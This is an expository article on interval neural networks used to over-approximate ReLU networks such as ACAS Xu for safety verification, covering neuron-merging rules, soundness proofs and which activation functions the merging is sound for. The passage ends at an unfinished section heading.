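# Interval neural networks as an abstraction for neural network verification, and how well they work in practice

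## What is an interval neural network, and why would a verifier want one?

An interval neural network (INN) is a neural network whose weights and biases are intervals, such as [−1, 1], instead of single numbers. A single input can therefore give many outputs, depending on which numbers are chosen from the intervals. Researchers in neural network verification, who try to prove that trained networks behave safely, use INNs as small substitutes for large networks. They merge groups of neurons and widen the weights into intervals so that the small network's possible outputs include every output of the large one. A safety guarantee for the small network then also holds for the large one.

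*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, NeurIPS 2019) introduced INNs for this purpose. The name is older. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) cites papers from 1998 to 2004 that used networks with interval weights, generally to represent uncertainty rather than to speed up the analysis of another network.

### Networks and safety properties

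A feed-forward network consists of an input layer of neurons, some hidden layers and an output layer. Each neuron after the input layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

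The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained a prototype of 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype and defines ten properties it should satisfy.

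Each ACAS Xu network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, for a total of 300.

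A safety property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the set. In Property 3 of Katz and colleagues, for example, the inputs describe an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. The condition is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. Testing cannot prove that the property holds, because the input set contains infinitely many points. Earlier certification work on the system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that even this cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

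Some properties reduce to output range analysis, which means computing a lower and an upper bound on each output over the input set. Property 1 is one: if the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft, the "clear of conflict" score must stay at or below 1,500. An upper bound of at most 1,500 on that output proves the property. Property 3 compares outputs with each other, because "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. Separate ranges prove this only if the lowest possible "clear of conflict" score is above the highest possible score for some other output, such as "strong left".

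### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU neuron is either active, and passes its input on, or inactive, and outputs zero. Fixing which neurons are active makes the network a linear function on the inputs that produce that pattern, and a standard linear programming solver can then check the property quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network.

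A cleverer algorithm can skip most of these combinations on many networks, but probably not on all of them. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof shows how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete logic puzzle, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then the expression

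1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails, and a single ReLU is enough to compute it. Add up the results for all the clauses, and the question of whether the formula has a solution becomes the question of whether the network's output can reach the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem too. (The full proof needs some extra neurons to force the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

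The difficulty also showed up in practice. When Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, it answered three within about a second and hit the four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, the three it answered were the ones where it could avoid splitting into cases. Their own tool, Reluplex, answered all eight, but it took about 110 hours in total to prove Property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four.

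Those timings are now out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, whose original running times ranged from seconds to days. The ACAS Xu networks are also small by current standards, with about 13,000 parameters each, while the same competition includes an image classifier with 138 million. Even with better tools, the worst-case running time is still exponential, and larger networks increase it.

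If a verifier could replace the 50 neurons in each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network with five, the number of ReLUs would fall from 300 to 30 and the number of mode combinations to about a billion. That is only a worst-case count, and the verifier would also have to handle interval weights. But the network is shrunk before verification starts, so in principle this saving can add to any the verifier makes itself.

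### What an over-approximation can prove

The smaller network will not behave exactly like the original, but for safety proofs it only has to be an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the original and possibly more.

Property 1, as above, limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500. If analysis of an over-approximation gives an upper bound of 1,400, the property holds, because the original network's outputs all lie within the over-approximated range. If the bound is 1,800 instead, the original network may exceed 1,500 for some input, or the over-approximation may have added outputs that the original never produces. The verifier cannot distinguish these cases from the bound alone, so it has to return "unknown".

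To prove a violation, someone has to find an input that violates the property when run through the original network. In the verification competition, when tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the tool that reports a violation to supply an input that the organisers can check. An over-approximation may suggest such an input. If that input is harmless in the original network, the analyst can try a more precise over-approximation, which is called refinement, for instance by splitting some merged neurons again.

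A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. A network that stands in for another is sound if it over-approximates the original. The competition's scoring gives some idea of how much verification researchers care about soundness, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for an "unknown", and a 150-point penalty for an incorrect answer. But a method that always reports that the output could be any number is sound and proves nothing. An INN's usefulness therefore depends on how many extra behaviours it allows and how much time it saves.

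### Two meanings of "abstraction"

Verification researchers call this kind of deliberate simplification "abstraction", but they use the word for two different things.

One approach is set propagation, in which the verifier keeps all the network's neurons and exact weights and pushes a whole set of inputs through it layer by layer. After each layer, it approximates the set of values the neurons could have by storing a simple shape, such as a box, that contains them all. AI² and DeepPoly, two well-known verification tools, work this way with shapes more expressive than boxes.

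The other is network abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one before any verifier runs, so the approximation is in the weights. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal compare this to predicate abstraction, a software verification technique that groups a program's states into a finite number of regions and analyses a simpler system with one state per region. Their method groups neurons instead.

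The two can work together, because a verifier can push sets of values through an INN just as it can through an ordinary network. However, a tool built for ordinary networks must be changed to accept interval weights. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal adapted one existing method, based on mixed-integer linear programming (optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). They believe other methods, including Reluplex, could be adapted too.

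### The definition

An INN in the sense of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal consists of:

- layers of neurons S₀, S₁, …, Sₖ, where S₀ is the input layer and Sₖ the output layer;
- for every edge from a neuron s to a neuron t in the next layer, a weight interval [Wˡ(s, t), Wᵘ(s, t)];
- for every neuron t outside the input layer, a bias interval [bˡ(t), bᵘ(t)].

To run the network, start with values for the input neurons. For each neuron t in the next layer, pick any weight w(s, t) from the interval on each incoming edge and any bias b(t) from the bias interval, and compute

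value of t = max(0, Σ w(s, t) · (value of s) + b(t)),

where the sum runs over all neurons s in the previous layer. Then go on to the next layer and pick again. An output belongs to the INN's result for a given input if some sequence of picks leads to it. An INN is therefore a relation between inputs and outputs. An ordinary network is a function, with exactly one output for each input.

Sotoudeh and Thakur define an INN's output using what they call instantiations, the ordinary networks obtained by choosing one number from every interval in the INN. The INN's output on a given input is the set of outputs that all its instantiations give on that input. Choosing all the weights at the start gives the same result as choosing them layer by layer, because a feed-forward network uses each weight only once per run. Sotoudeh and Thakur also let each layer have its own activation function, whereas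 Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal apply ReLU everywhere, including the output layer, so their INNs never give a negative output.

### A small example

Sotoudeh and Thakur give an INN that is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLU neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y. All the biases are zero, and the weights are as follows:

| To | From | Weight interval |
|---|---|---|
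| h₁ | x₁ | [−1, 1] |
| h₁ | x₂ | [0, 2] |
| h₂ | x₁ | [−3, −2] |
| h₂ | x₂ | [1, 2] |
| y | h₁ | [0, 1] |
| y | h₂ | [0, 1] |

If both inputs are 1, the weighted sum for h₁ ranges from −1 + 0 = −1 to 1 + 2 = 3, so after the ReLU h₁ lies between 0 and 3. The sum for h₂ ranges from −3 + 1 = −2 to −2 + 2 = 0, so after the ReLU h₂ is always 0. The output is therefore h₁ times a number between 0 and 1, which gives the set [0, 3]. One instantiation has weights 0 and 2 into h₁, −2.5 and 1.5 into h₂, and 0.5 and 1 into the output. It gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 1, which is inside the set.

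A verifier needs the output range over a set of inputs. Suppose x₂ is 1 and x₁ varies from 0 to 1. For a given x₁, the largest possible h₁ is x₁ + 2 and the largest possible h₂ is 2 − 2x₁. The output is therefore at most 4 − x₁, which is largest at x₁ = 0, and the output range is [0, 4]. If this INN were an over-approximation of some larger network, this range would prove that the larger network's output never exceeds 4.5 on these inputs, but it wouldn't show whether the output can exceed 3.5.

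Plain interval arithmetic gives a looser upper bound. It bounds h₁ by 3 and h₂ by 2 separately, then adds them to get 5. No single input can produce both values, because h₁ = 3 requires x₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₁ = 0, but interval arithmetic does not track this. A bound of 5 is too loose to prove that the output stays below 4.5. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the older work on interval-weighted networks defined the output through interval arithmetic, so the two uses of the name differ in how they define the output as well as in purpose.

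### One input at a time

An INN over-approximates an ordinary network if, for every input, the ordinary network's output is among the INN's outputs. Different instantiations of the INN may produce the matching output for different inputs, so no single instantiation has to match the ordinary network on all of them.

A network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Merging the two neurons gives an INN with one hidden neuron, whose output is 2 · max(0, w·x) for any w between −1 and 1. The original network outputs 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1, and the INN can match it with w = 0.5 for the first input and w = −0.5 for the second. No fixed weight works for both, because a single ReLU without a bias is zero on at least one side of the origin. The INN covers the original network only because w can take a different value for each input. This freedom also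 makes the INN less precise, since for x = 1 it allows every output from 0 to 2.

### Why ordinary networks count as interval networks

Any ordinary network is an INN in which every weight and bias is an interval with equal endpoints. For example, a weight of 7 is the interval [7, 7]. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define a neural network this way.

The merging procedure takes an INN and returns an INN, which makes the method simpler to use because the procedure can be repeated. Merging neurons in an ordinary network produces intervals, so a procedure that accepted only ordinary networks could run just once. The soundness guarantee holds for INNs in general, so an analyst can merge some neurons of an ACAS Xu network, compute the output range, and merge the result further if the analysis is still too slow. Each network in the chain covers the one before it, so the last one still covers the original.

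## How does merging neurons give a smaller network that still covers the original?

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal build the smaller network only from the original's weights and biases, not from a particular property or set of inputs, so an analyst can use the same small network to check many properties. The construction works for any grouping of the neurons, although the grouping affects how precise the result is.

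### The merging rule

The analyst first chooses a partition, which divides the neurons of each layer into groups. Each group becomes a single neuron in the new network. Each input and output neuron stays in its own group, so both networks take the same inputs and their outputs are directly comparable. Groups in the hidden layers can be any size.

For a group A in one layer and a group B in the next, the new weight and bias intervals come from four steps:

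1. Collect the weights on all edges that lead from a neuron in A to a neuron in B.
2. Take their interval hull, which is the smallest interval that contains them all.
3. Multiply both ends of the hull by the number of neurons in A. This number is the scaling factor.
4. For the bias of B, take the interval hull of the biases of its neurons, without multiplying.

If the network already has interval weights, the hull runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. In the notation of the INN definition, with |A| for the number of neurons in A, the new weight interval has the ends

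Ŵˡ(A, B) = |A| · min Wˡ(s, t) and Ŵᵘ(A, B) = |A| · max Wᵘ(s, t),

where s runs over the neurons in A and t over those in B.

In an example by Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, a group of two neurons feeds another group of two, and the four edges between them have weights 7, 10, 8 and 11. The hull of these weights is [7, 11]. The source group has two neurons, so the hull is multiplied by two and the merged edge gets the interval [14, 22]. The size of the target group doesn't affect this interval.

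Two neighbouring hidden layers in an ACAS Xu network have 50 × 50 = 2,500 weights between them. Merging the neurons in each layer into five groups of ten replaces these weights with 25 intervals, each ten times the hull of 100 weights. Each weight belongs to only one hull, so a program can compute all the intervals in a single pass over the weights.

There are other sound ways to merge neurons. For example, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rule in the tool CORA that puts the interval into the biases instead of the weights and relies on bounds for the merged neurons' values.

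### Why the hull alone is not enough

The hull contains every original weight, but Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use a tiny example to show that this isn't enough to cover the original network. One input feeds two hidden neurons, which both feed one output. Every weight is 1 and there are no biases, so for the input 1, each hidden neuron has the value 1 and the output is 2.

Merging the two hidden neurons without scaling gives a chain of three neurons, with the weight interval [1, 1] on both edges. For the input 1, this chain can only output 1, so it misses the original network's output of 2. A verifier that relied on the chain would wrongly report that the original network's output is below 1.5 for this input.

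After the merge, the output neuron receives one contribution instead of two. The scaling factor compensates by raising the weight of the edge from the merged neuron to 2. The edge from the input neuron keeps its weight of 1 because that neuron is the only member of its group.

In this example the two hidden neurons always have the same value, and then an interval isn't really needed. If all the neurons in a source group have the value v, their contributions add up to

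w₁v + w₂v + … + wₙv = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) · v,

so one ordinary edge with the summed weight does the same job. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, works out when an analyst can shrink a whole network this way. The neurons in a group must have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. The smaller network is then an ordinary network that computes exactly the same outputs as the original.

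In one of Prabhakar's examples, a group of two neurons feeds one neuron with the weights 1 and 3 and another with the weights 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the two target neurons can be merged, and the edge between the groups gets the weight 4. The interval rule would give the same edge the weight 2 · [1, 3] = [2, 6], which contains 4 but is wider than necessary because the rule doesn't use the totals.

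Prabhakar acknowledges that in many networks, exact merging cannot combine many neurons. In the first hidden layer, it can only combine neurons with identical incoming weights, because each input neuron is its own group. Prabhakar also defines a looser version in which the biases and totals may differ by a small amount δ. This still produces an ordinary network, but its outputs only approximate the original's, and Prabhakar derives a bound on the difference.

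In most groups, then, the neurons have different values, and the weight that would reproduce their combined contribution changes with the input. Most of the soundness proof for INNs shows that the scaled hull always contains this weight.

### Why the scaled network covers the original

The two networks have different numbers of neurons, so the proof needs a rule for matching values in one to values in the other. In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's rule, a merged neuron's value counts as a match if it lies between the smallest and largest values in its group, inclusive. For example, if the three neurons in a group have the values 2, 5 and 11 in the original network, any value from 2 to 11 is a match.

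They then prove that whenever values v in one layer of the original network lead to values v′ in the next, the small network can reach every match for v′ from some match for v. They prove this by merging the neurons in the source layer first, then those in the target layer.

On the source side, let the neurons in a group have the values v₁, …, vₙ, and let their edges to some neuron t have the weights w₁, …, wₙ. The merged neuron takes the average of the values, v̄ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n. For t to receive the same amount as before, the merged edge needs a weight w such that w · v̄ = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. Solving for w gives

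w = n · (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ).

The fraction is an average of the original weights, each counted in proportion to its neuron's value. As long as none of the values is negative, this average lies between the smallest and the largest weight. So w lies within the scaled hull, which runs from n times the smallest weight to n times the largest.

We can check this with the weights from before. Suppose the two source neurons have values 1 and 3. Their edges to a target t₁ have weights 7 and 10, and their edges to t₂ have weights 8 and 11. Then t₁ receives 7 · 1 + 10 · 3 = 37 and t₂ receives 8 · 1 + 11 · 3 = 41. The merged source neuron has the value 2, so its edges to t₁ and t₂ need weights of 18.5 and 20.5. Merging only the source neurons gives these edges the intervals [14, 20] and [16, 22], which contain these weights.

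The target side needs no scaling, because a merged target only has to match one value between the smallest and largest in its group, not their sum. Without biases, t₁ and t₂ have the values 37 and 41, and the merged target must be able to reach everything in between. A value of 39 requires a weight of 19.5, halfway between 18.5 and 20.5. In general, any value between two targets' values is a blend of the two. The same blend of their weights and biases produces it, and the hull contains all such blends. For [14, 20] and [16, 22], the hull is [14, 22], as in the direct calculation.

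The ReLU complicates this when t₁'s weighted sum is negative and t₂'s is positive. In that case t₁ has the value zero, and an equal blend of their weights doesn't generally give half of t₂'s value. But as the blend moves from t₁'s weights to t₂'s, the weighted sum passes through every number in between, so after the ReLU the merged neuron takes every value from zero up to t₂'s. If both sums are negative, t₁, t₂ and every blend give zero, so any blend works.

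Each input neuron is a group of one, so an input's only match is itself. From that input, the small network can reach every match for the original's values in the first hidden layer, then every match in the second, and so on up to the output layer. Each output neuron is also a group of one, so the only match for the original's output is that same output. Therefore, for every input, the small network can produce the original's output.

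### A shorter proof

Sotoudeh and Thakur simplify the argument by following just one match through the network, in which every merged neuron has the average value of its group. Their proof also gives an explicit method for choosing the weights.

They illustrate the construction by adding outputs to the absolute-value network, whose hidden neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The first output adds the two hidden values, the second copies the first neuron's value, and the third copies the second neuron's value. Merging the hidden neurons gives an incoming weight interval of [−1, 1] and outgoing intervals of [2, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 2] to the three outputs.

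The incoming weight is again 0.5 for x = 1 and −0.5 for x = −1, so the merged neuron takes the average hidden value, 0.5, in both cases. For x = 1, the original network's outputs are 1, 1 and 0, which the merged network reproduces with outgoing weights 2, 2 and 0. For x = −1, the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, which require outgoing weights 2, 0 and 2. The outgoing weights may therefore also have to change with the input.

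Sotoudeh and Thakur define the merged weights a little differently, as a set that includes every blend of the original weights between two groups, multiplied by the size of the source group. A program can't list the infinitely many blends, but Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that for intervals it is enough to consider the finitely many cases where a single neuron represents each group. The result is again the scaled hull of the original weights.

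### Where the proof needs non-negative values

The source-side step fails if some of the values in a group are negative. For example, if two neurons have the values 3 and −1 and the weights 1 and 0, their weighted sum is 3 and their average value is 1. The merged edge would then need a weight of 3, which is outside the scaled hull [0, 2].

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this step for arbitrary real numbers, which is too general. Their proof replaces each weight with the smallest one and concludes that the sum cannot increase. This is true for non-negative values, but multiplying by a negative value reverses the inequality. Sotoudeh and Thakur explicitly require non-negative values in their version.

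The theorem is still correct for ReLU networks, because the values leaving a hidden layer have passed through a ReLU and are never negative. Inputs can be negative, as the angle to the intruder can be in ACAS Xu, but input neurons stay unmerged. Each is a group of one, so the required weight is the original weight, whatever the sign of the value. The target-side step doesn't need non-negative values, because both targets receive the same values from the previous layer and only the weights differ. With an activation function that can give negative outputs, the source-side step would not hold in general.

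Both proofs also have a small gap, because they divide by the average and don't mention the case where it is zero. The gap is trivial to fill if no value is negative, since the average is then zero only when every neuron in the group is zero. In that case, neither the group nor a merged neuron with the value zero contributes anything to the next layer, so any weight in the interval works. If negative values were possible, the gap would be serious. For example, the values 1 and −1 have an average of zero, but with the weights 1 and 0 they contribute 1, while a merged neuron with the value zero contributes 0 whatever its weight.

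### When the order of merging matters

Repeated merging always gives a network that covers the original. However, Lal and Prabhakar (2023) point out in *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that the final weights can depend on the sequence of merges, even if the final groups are the same.

Three neurons are enough to see this. Let a, b and c feed a neuron t with the weights 1, 2 and 3, and merge all three into one. The merged edge to t can end up with four different intervals:

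| Order of merging | Weights after the first merge | Final interval |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c at once | – | 3 · [1, 3] = [3, 9] |
| a with b, then c | [2, 4] and 3 | 2 · [2, 4] = [4, 8] |
| b with c, then a | 1 and [4, 6] | 2 · [1, 6] = [2, 12] |
| a with c, then b | 2 and [2, 6] | 2 · [2, 6] = [4, 12] |

The second merge always multiplies weights by two because it combines two neurons, even though one of them already represents two. Merging a and b first, and then c, multiplies the weights of a and b by four in total but c's weight by only two. Merging all three at once multiplies every weight by three.

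The interval [4, 8] is sound even though it is narrower than [3, 9], because after two merges the proof first averages a and b, then averages the result with c. Suppose a has the value 1 and b and c are zero, so that t receives 1. The first average is 1/2 and the second is 1/4, so the merged neuron's edge needs a weight of 4 to give t the value 1, and 4 is within [4, 8]. With the plain average of all three, 1/3, the edge would need a weight of 3, which is outside the interval.

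Merging a and b first gives a tighter interval for t than merging all three neurons at once, but this isn't true for every target. If the same three neurons also feed a neuron u with weights 3, 2 and 1, merging a and b first gives a wider interval for the edge to u, [2, 12].

### Storing the group size on the neuron

Lal and Prabhakar avoid the problem with what they call an annotated INN. Each neuron s has a count L(s), which is the number of original neurons it stands for, and the count enters the calculation when the network runs. For a ReLU network, the value of a neuron t is

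value of t = max(0, Σ w(s, t) · L(s) · (value of s) + b(t)),

where w(s, t) and b(t) are again any numbers from their intervals. In an ordinary network every count is 1, and the formula is the usual one. To merge a group, an analyst adds up the counts and takes the plain hull of the weights and of the biases, with no scaling.

After one merge of an ordinary network, the two kinds of INN are equivalent. In the example with the weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, the annotated network has the interval [7, 11] and a count of 2 on the source neuron, which allows the same contributions as the interval [14, 22]. The two kinds differ from the second merge on. In the annotated network, merging a and b gives the interval [1, 2] and a count of 2, and adding c gives [1, 3] and 3. Merging b and c first gives [2, 3] and 2, and adding a also gives [1, 3] and 3. Hulls and sums don't depend on the order of merging,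 so each partition of the original network gives exactly one annotated network.

The counts also restore the plain average in the proof. When Lal and Prabhakar match values between the two networks, they weight each neuron by its count, so a neuron that stands for a and b gets twice the weight of c. The merged neuron's value is then (a + b + c)/3, regardless of merge order.

Lal and Prabhakar often call their annotated networks simply INNs. This can be confusing because *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, a paper by Bondalakunta and Prabhakar from the same 2023 conference, uses the name for networks without counts. If a neuron stands for three others and its outgoing edge has the interval [1, 3], an annotated INN multiplies the neuron's value by a number between 3 and 9, while an INN without counts multiplies it by a number between 1 and 3.

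### Splitting groups again

Lal and Prabhakar introduced the counts mainly for refinement, where an analyst splits merged neurons again. Repeated scaling can make the resulting larger network less precise than the one before, although the analyst would expect it to be at least as precise.

Suppose a fourth neuron, d, also feeds t with a weight of 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all four neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, so that they always share one value, and so does any neuron merged from them. Merging all four at once gives the interval 4 · [1, 3] = [4, 12]. When the shared value is 1, t therefore receives between 4 and 12. (The true amount is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9.)

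If we split off d and merge the other three neurons, starting with b and c, their edge has the interval [2, 12]. Since d adds 3, t receives between 5 and 15. The split has made the network larger and its upper bound worse. With counts, the three merged neurons contribute between 3 and 9, so t receives between 6 and 12, which is inside the earlier range.

For annotated ReLU networks in general, the coarser network covers the finer one as long as the analyst only splits existing groups. Merging the split groups back together gives exactly the coarser network, because each partition gives only one merged network, and a merged network always covers the network it came from.

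The condition about splitting existing groups matters because a new network whose groups cut across the old ones may have outputs that the old network lacked, even if it has more neurons. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which uses repeated refinement to explain networks' decisions, has the same problem with its own merging method. It solves this by allowing new merges only among neurons that the coarser network had already merged.

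An analyst who still has the original network can also avoid using the counts by returning to that network for every refinement and merging each new set of groups in a single step. The scaling then happens only once, and the result is equivalent to the annotated network for the same groups.

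## For which activation functions is the merging sound?

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove their merging rule sound only for ReLU networks. Many networks use other activation functions, and the proof can't handle those that give negative values. Sotoudeh and Thakur work out which functions allow the same kind of merging. Their guarantee covers every continuous function that never gives a negative output, including ReLU and the sigmoid. It excludes Leaky ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which are also common, because the merged network's output range can then fail to contain the original network's output. For these functions, the analyst has to modify the network before merging.

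### Abstract neural networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove their results for what they call abstract neural networks, a broader class than INNs. An abstract neural network has a set of possible weight matrices for each layer, and to run it, we pick one matrix from each set. An INN is the special case in which each set contains all the matrices whose entries lie in given intervals, with one interval for each weight.

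A program can only store sets with a simple description, and verification researchers call a family of such sets an abstract domain. Intervals are one example. Octagons can also limit the sum or difference of any two weights, with constraints such as a + b ≤ 2 or a − b ≤ 1. Polyhedra allow any linear constraints on the weights.

The extra constraints can preserve relationships that intervals lose. In the absolute-value network with three outputs, the first output is always the sum of the other two. The merged network's outgoing intervals, [2, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 2], allow the weights 2, 2 and 2, so for the input 1 the INN can output 1, 1 and 1, which breaks the relationship. An octagon can include the constraint that the second and third weights add up to 2, which keeps the first output equal to the sum of the other two.

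However, octagons need more storage than intervals. If an analyst merges the neurons in each of two neighbouring ACAS Xu layers into five groups, the 25 merged weights between the layers need 50 interval endpoints. An octagon over the same weights can have up to 2 · 25² = 1,250 constraints. Sotoudeh and Thakur report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show whether the added precision justifies the extra storage.

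### Why finitely many merged matrices are enough

A layer's weights form a matrix with one row for each target neuron and one column for each source neuron. To merge a group of source neurons, Sotoudeh and Thakur replace its columns with a weighted average whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to one. They do the same with the rows of each target group, then multiply each merged column by the number of neurons in its source group.

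The new layer's set must contain every merged matrix that such blends can give.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a layer of three source and three target neurons, whose weight matrix has the rows (1, −2, 3), (4, −5, 6) and (7, −8, 9). They merge source neurons 1 and 2, and target neurons 1 and 3. The simplest blends give all the weight to one neuron in each group, which leaves four merged matrices:

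| Source neuron chosen | Target neuron chosen | Rows of the merged matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 3) and (8, 6) |
| 2 | 1 | (−4, 3) and (−10, 6) |
| 1 | 3 | (14, 9) and (8, 6) |
| 2 | 3 | (−16, 9) and (−10, 6) |

Suppose we blend the source neurons in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25, and the target neurons equally. Both rows of the merged matrix are then (3.5, 6). This matrix is a blend of the four matrices in the table, with coefficients 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. Each coefficient is the product of a source proportion and a target proportion, such as 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.375.

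The same multiplication works for any layer and any partition, so every merged matrix is a blend of the finitely many merged matrices that use one neuron per group. A set is convex if it contains every blend of its members. Intervals, octagons and polyhedra all describe convex sets, so if one of these sets contains those finitely many matrices, it contains every merged matrix. For intervals, the result in this example is [−16, 14] and [3, 9] in the first row and [−10, 8] and [6, 6] in the second, which matches the interval merging rule.

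The number of choices is finite but can still be very large. With five groups of ten neurons on each side, there are 10⁵ · 10⁵ = 10 billion ways to choose one neuron per group. An INN avoids this problem because a program can compute each interval separately. For octagons, the program can work through the weights two at a time, but there is no such obvious shortcut for polyhedra.

This simplification can fail for sets that aren't convex. Suppose a program stored only the matrices with one neuron per group, without the blends between them. In the absolute-value network, the merged neuron's incoming weight would be either 1 or −1, so the first output for the input 1 would be 2 or 0. The correct output is 1, which requires an incoming weight of 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that a slightly weaker condition than convexity would be enough, but they know of no non-convex abstract domain that meets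 it.

### The two conditions

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the merged network over-approximates the original, for any partition, if every activation function f meets two conditions:

1. f never gives a negative output.
2. f has the weakened intermediate value property. For any numbers a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, there is a number b between a₁ and aₙ, inclusive, such that f(b) = (f(a₁) + f(a₂) + … + f(aₙ))/n.

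The source-side step of the ReLU proof needs the first condition, which ensures that the weight required on a merged edge lies within the scaled hull.

The second condition is for the target side. A merged neuron's weighted sum can be any number between the smallest and largest sums in its group. The property guarantees that applying the activation function to some sum in this range gives the group's average activation value, which the merged neuron has to match.

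Every continuous function has the property, because a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values. Some discontinuous functions have it too. Sotoudeh and Thakur construct one that takes every rational value, and no irrational value, on every interval. The average of rational numbers is rational, so the function always takes their average as a value.

For more ordinary functions, the conditions are easy to check:

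| Function | Definition | Never negative? | Reaches every average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | yes | yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | yes | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise cx (for example, c = 0.5) | no, if c > 0 | yes |
| Tanh | (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1) | no | yes |
| Threshold | x if x ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | yes | no |

The theorem requires non-negative outputs from every activation function, but the proof only uses this for layers with merged neurons. The output layer can therefore give negative values, as it does in several of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, and so can any hidden layer left unmerged.

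### Negative outputs

To show why the first condition matters, Sotoudeh and Thakur replace the ReLUs in the three-output network with Leaky ReLUs that halve negative numbers. For x = 1, the hidden neurons receive 1 and −1, so their values are 1 and −0.5. The first output is their sum and the other two are copies of them, which gives (0.5, 1, −0.5).

The merged network has one hidden neuron, whose outgoing weights are all non-negative, so each output is either zero or has the same sign as the hidden neuron. The second output can be 1 only if the hidden neuron is positive, but then the third output cannot be −0.5. Therefore, no choice of weights gives the original network's outputs.

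With an average hidden value of 0.25, the second output would need a weight of 4 and the third a weight of −2, both outside the interval [0, 2].

Checking the range of each output separately would not reveal the error. For x = 1, the merged neuron can take any value from −0.5 to 1, so each output has the range [−1, 2]. This range contains the original network's outputs, 0.5, 1 and −0.5, but the merged network cannot produce all three together. A verifier can therefore declare an unsafe network safe. Suppose the property is that the second and third outputs never have opposite signs. The merged network satisfies it for every input, but the original violates it at x = 1.

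In a deeper network, even the range of a single output can be wrong. Suppose we add layers that compute the smaller of y₂ and −y₃, where y₂ and y₃ are the second and third outputs above. These layers need only a few Leaky ReLUs, which we can leave unmerged. For x = 1, the original network outputs 0.5. In the merged network, y₂ and y₃ never have opposite signs, so the output is never above zero.

Sotoudeh and Thakur generalize the counterexample to a theorem. If an activation function takes both negative and positive values, and the abstract domains are at least as precise as intervals, then some network using that function has a partition of its neurons for which the merged network does not over-approximate the original.

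The proof needs only two hidden neurons, with incoming weights p and q such that f(p) is negative and f(q) is positive. Each neuron feeds its own output with a weight of 1, so the input 1 produces two outputs with opposite signs. After merging, both outgoing weights lie in [0, 2], so the outputs can't have opposite signs. Replacing intervals with octagons or polyhedra doesn't help, because a more precise domain only removes possible weights.

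Despite the theorem, merging can still be sound for some Leaky ReLU or tanh networks. If all the neurons in each group have the same sign whenever the network runs, the required weights still lie within the scaled hull. But an analyst would have to show this for the specific network rather than rely on the general guarantee.

It also leaves out functions whose outputs are all negative or zero, which are safe if they meet the second condition. Reversing the sign of every value in a group doesn't change the weight required in the ReLU proof, so the source-side step works as long as a group's values don't have mixed signs.

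### Gaps in the activation function

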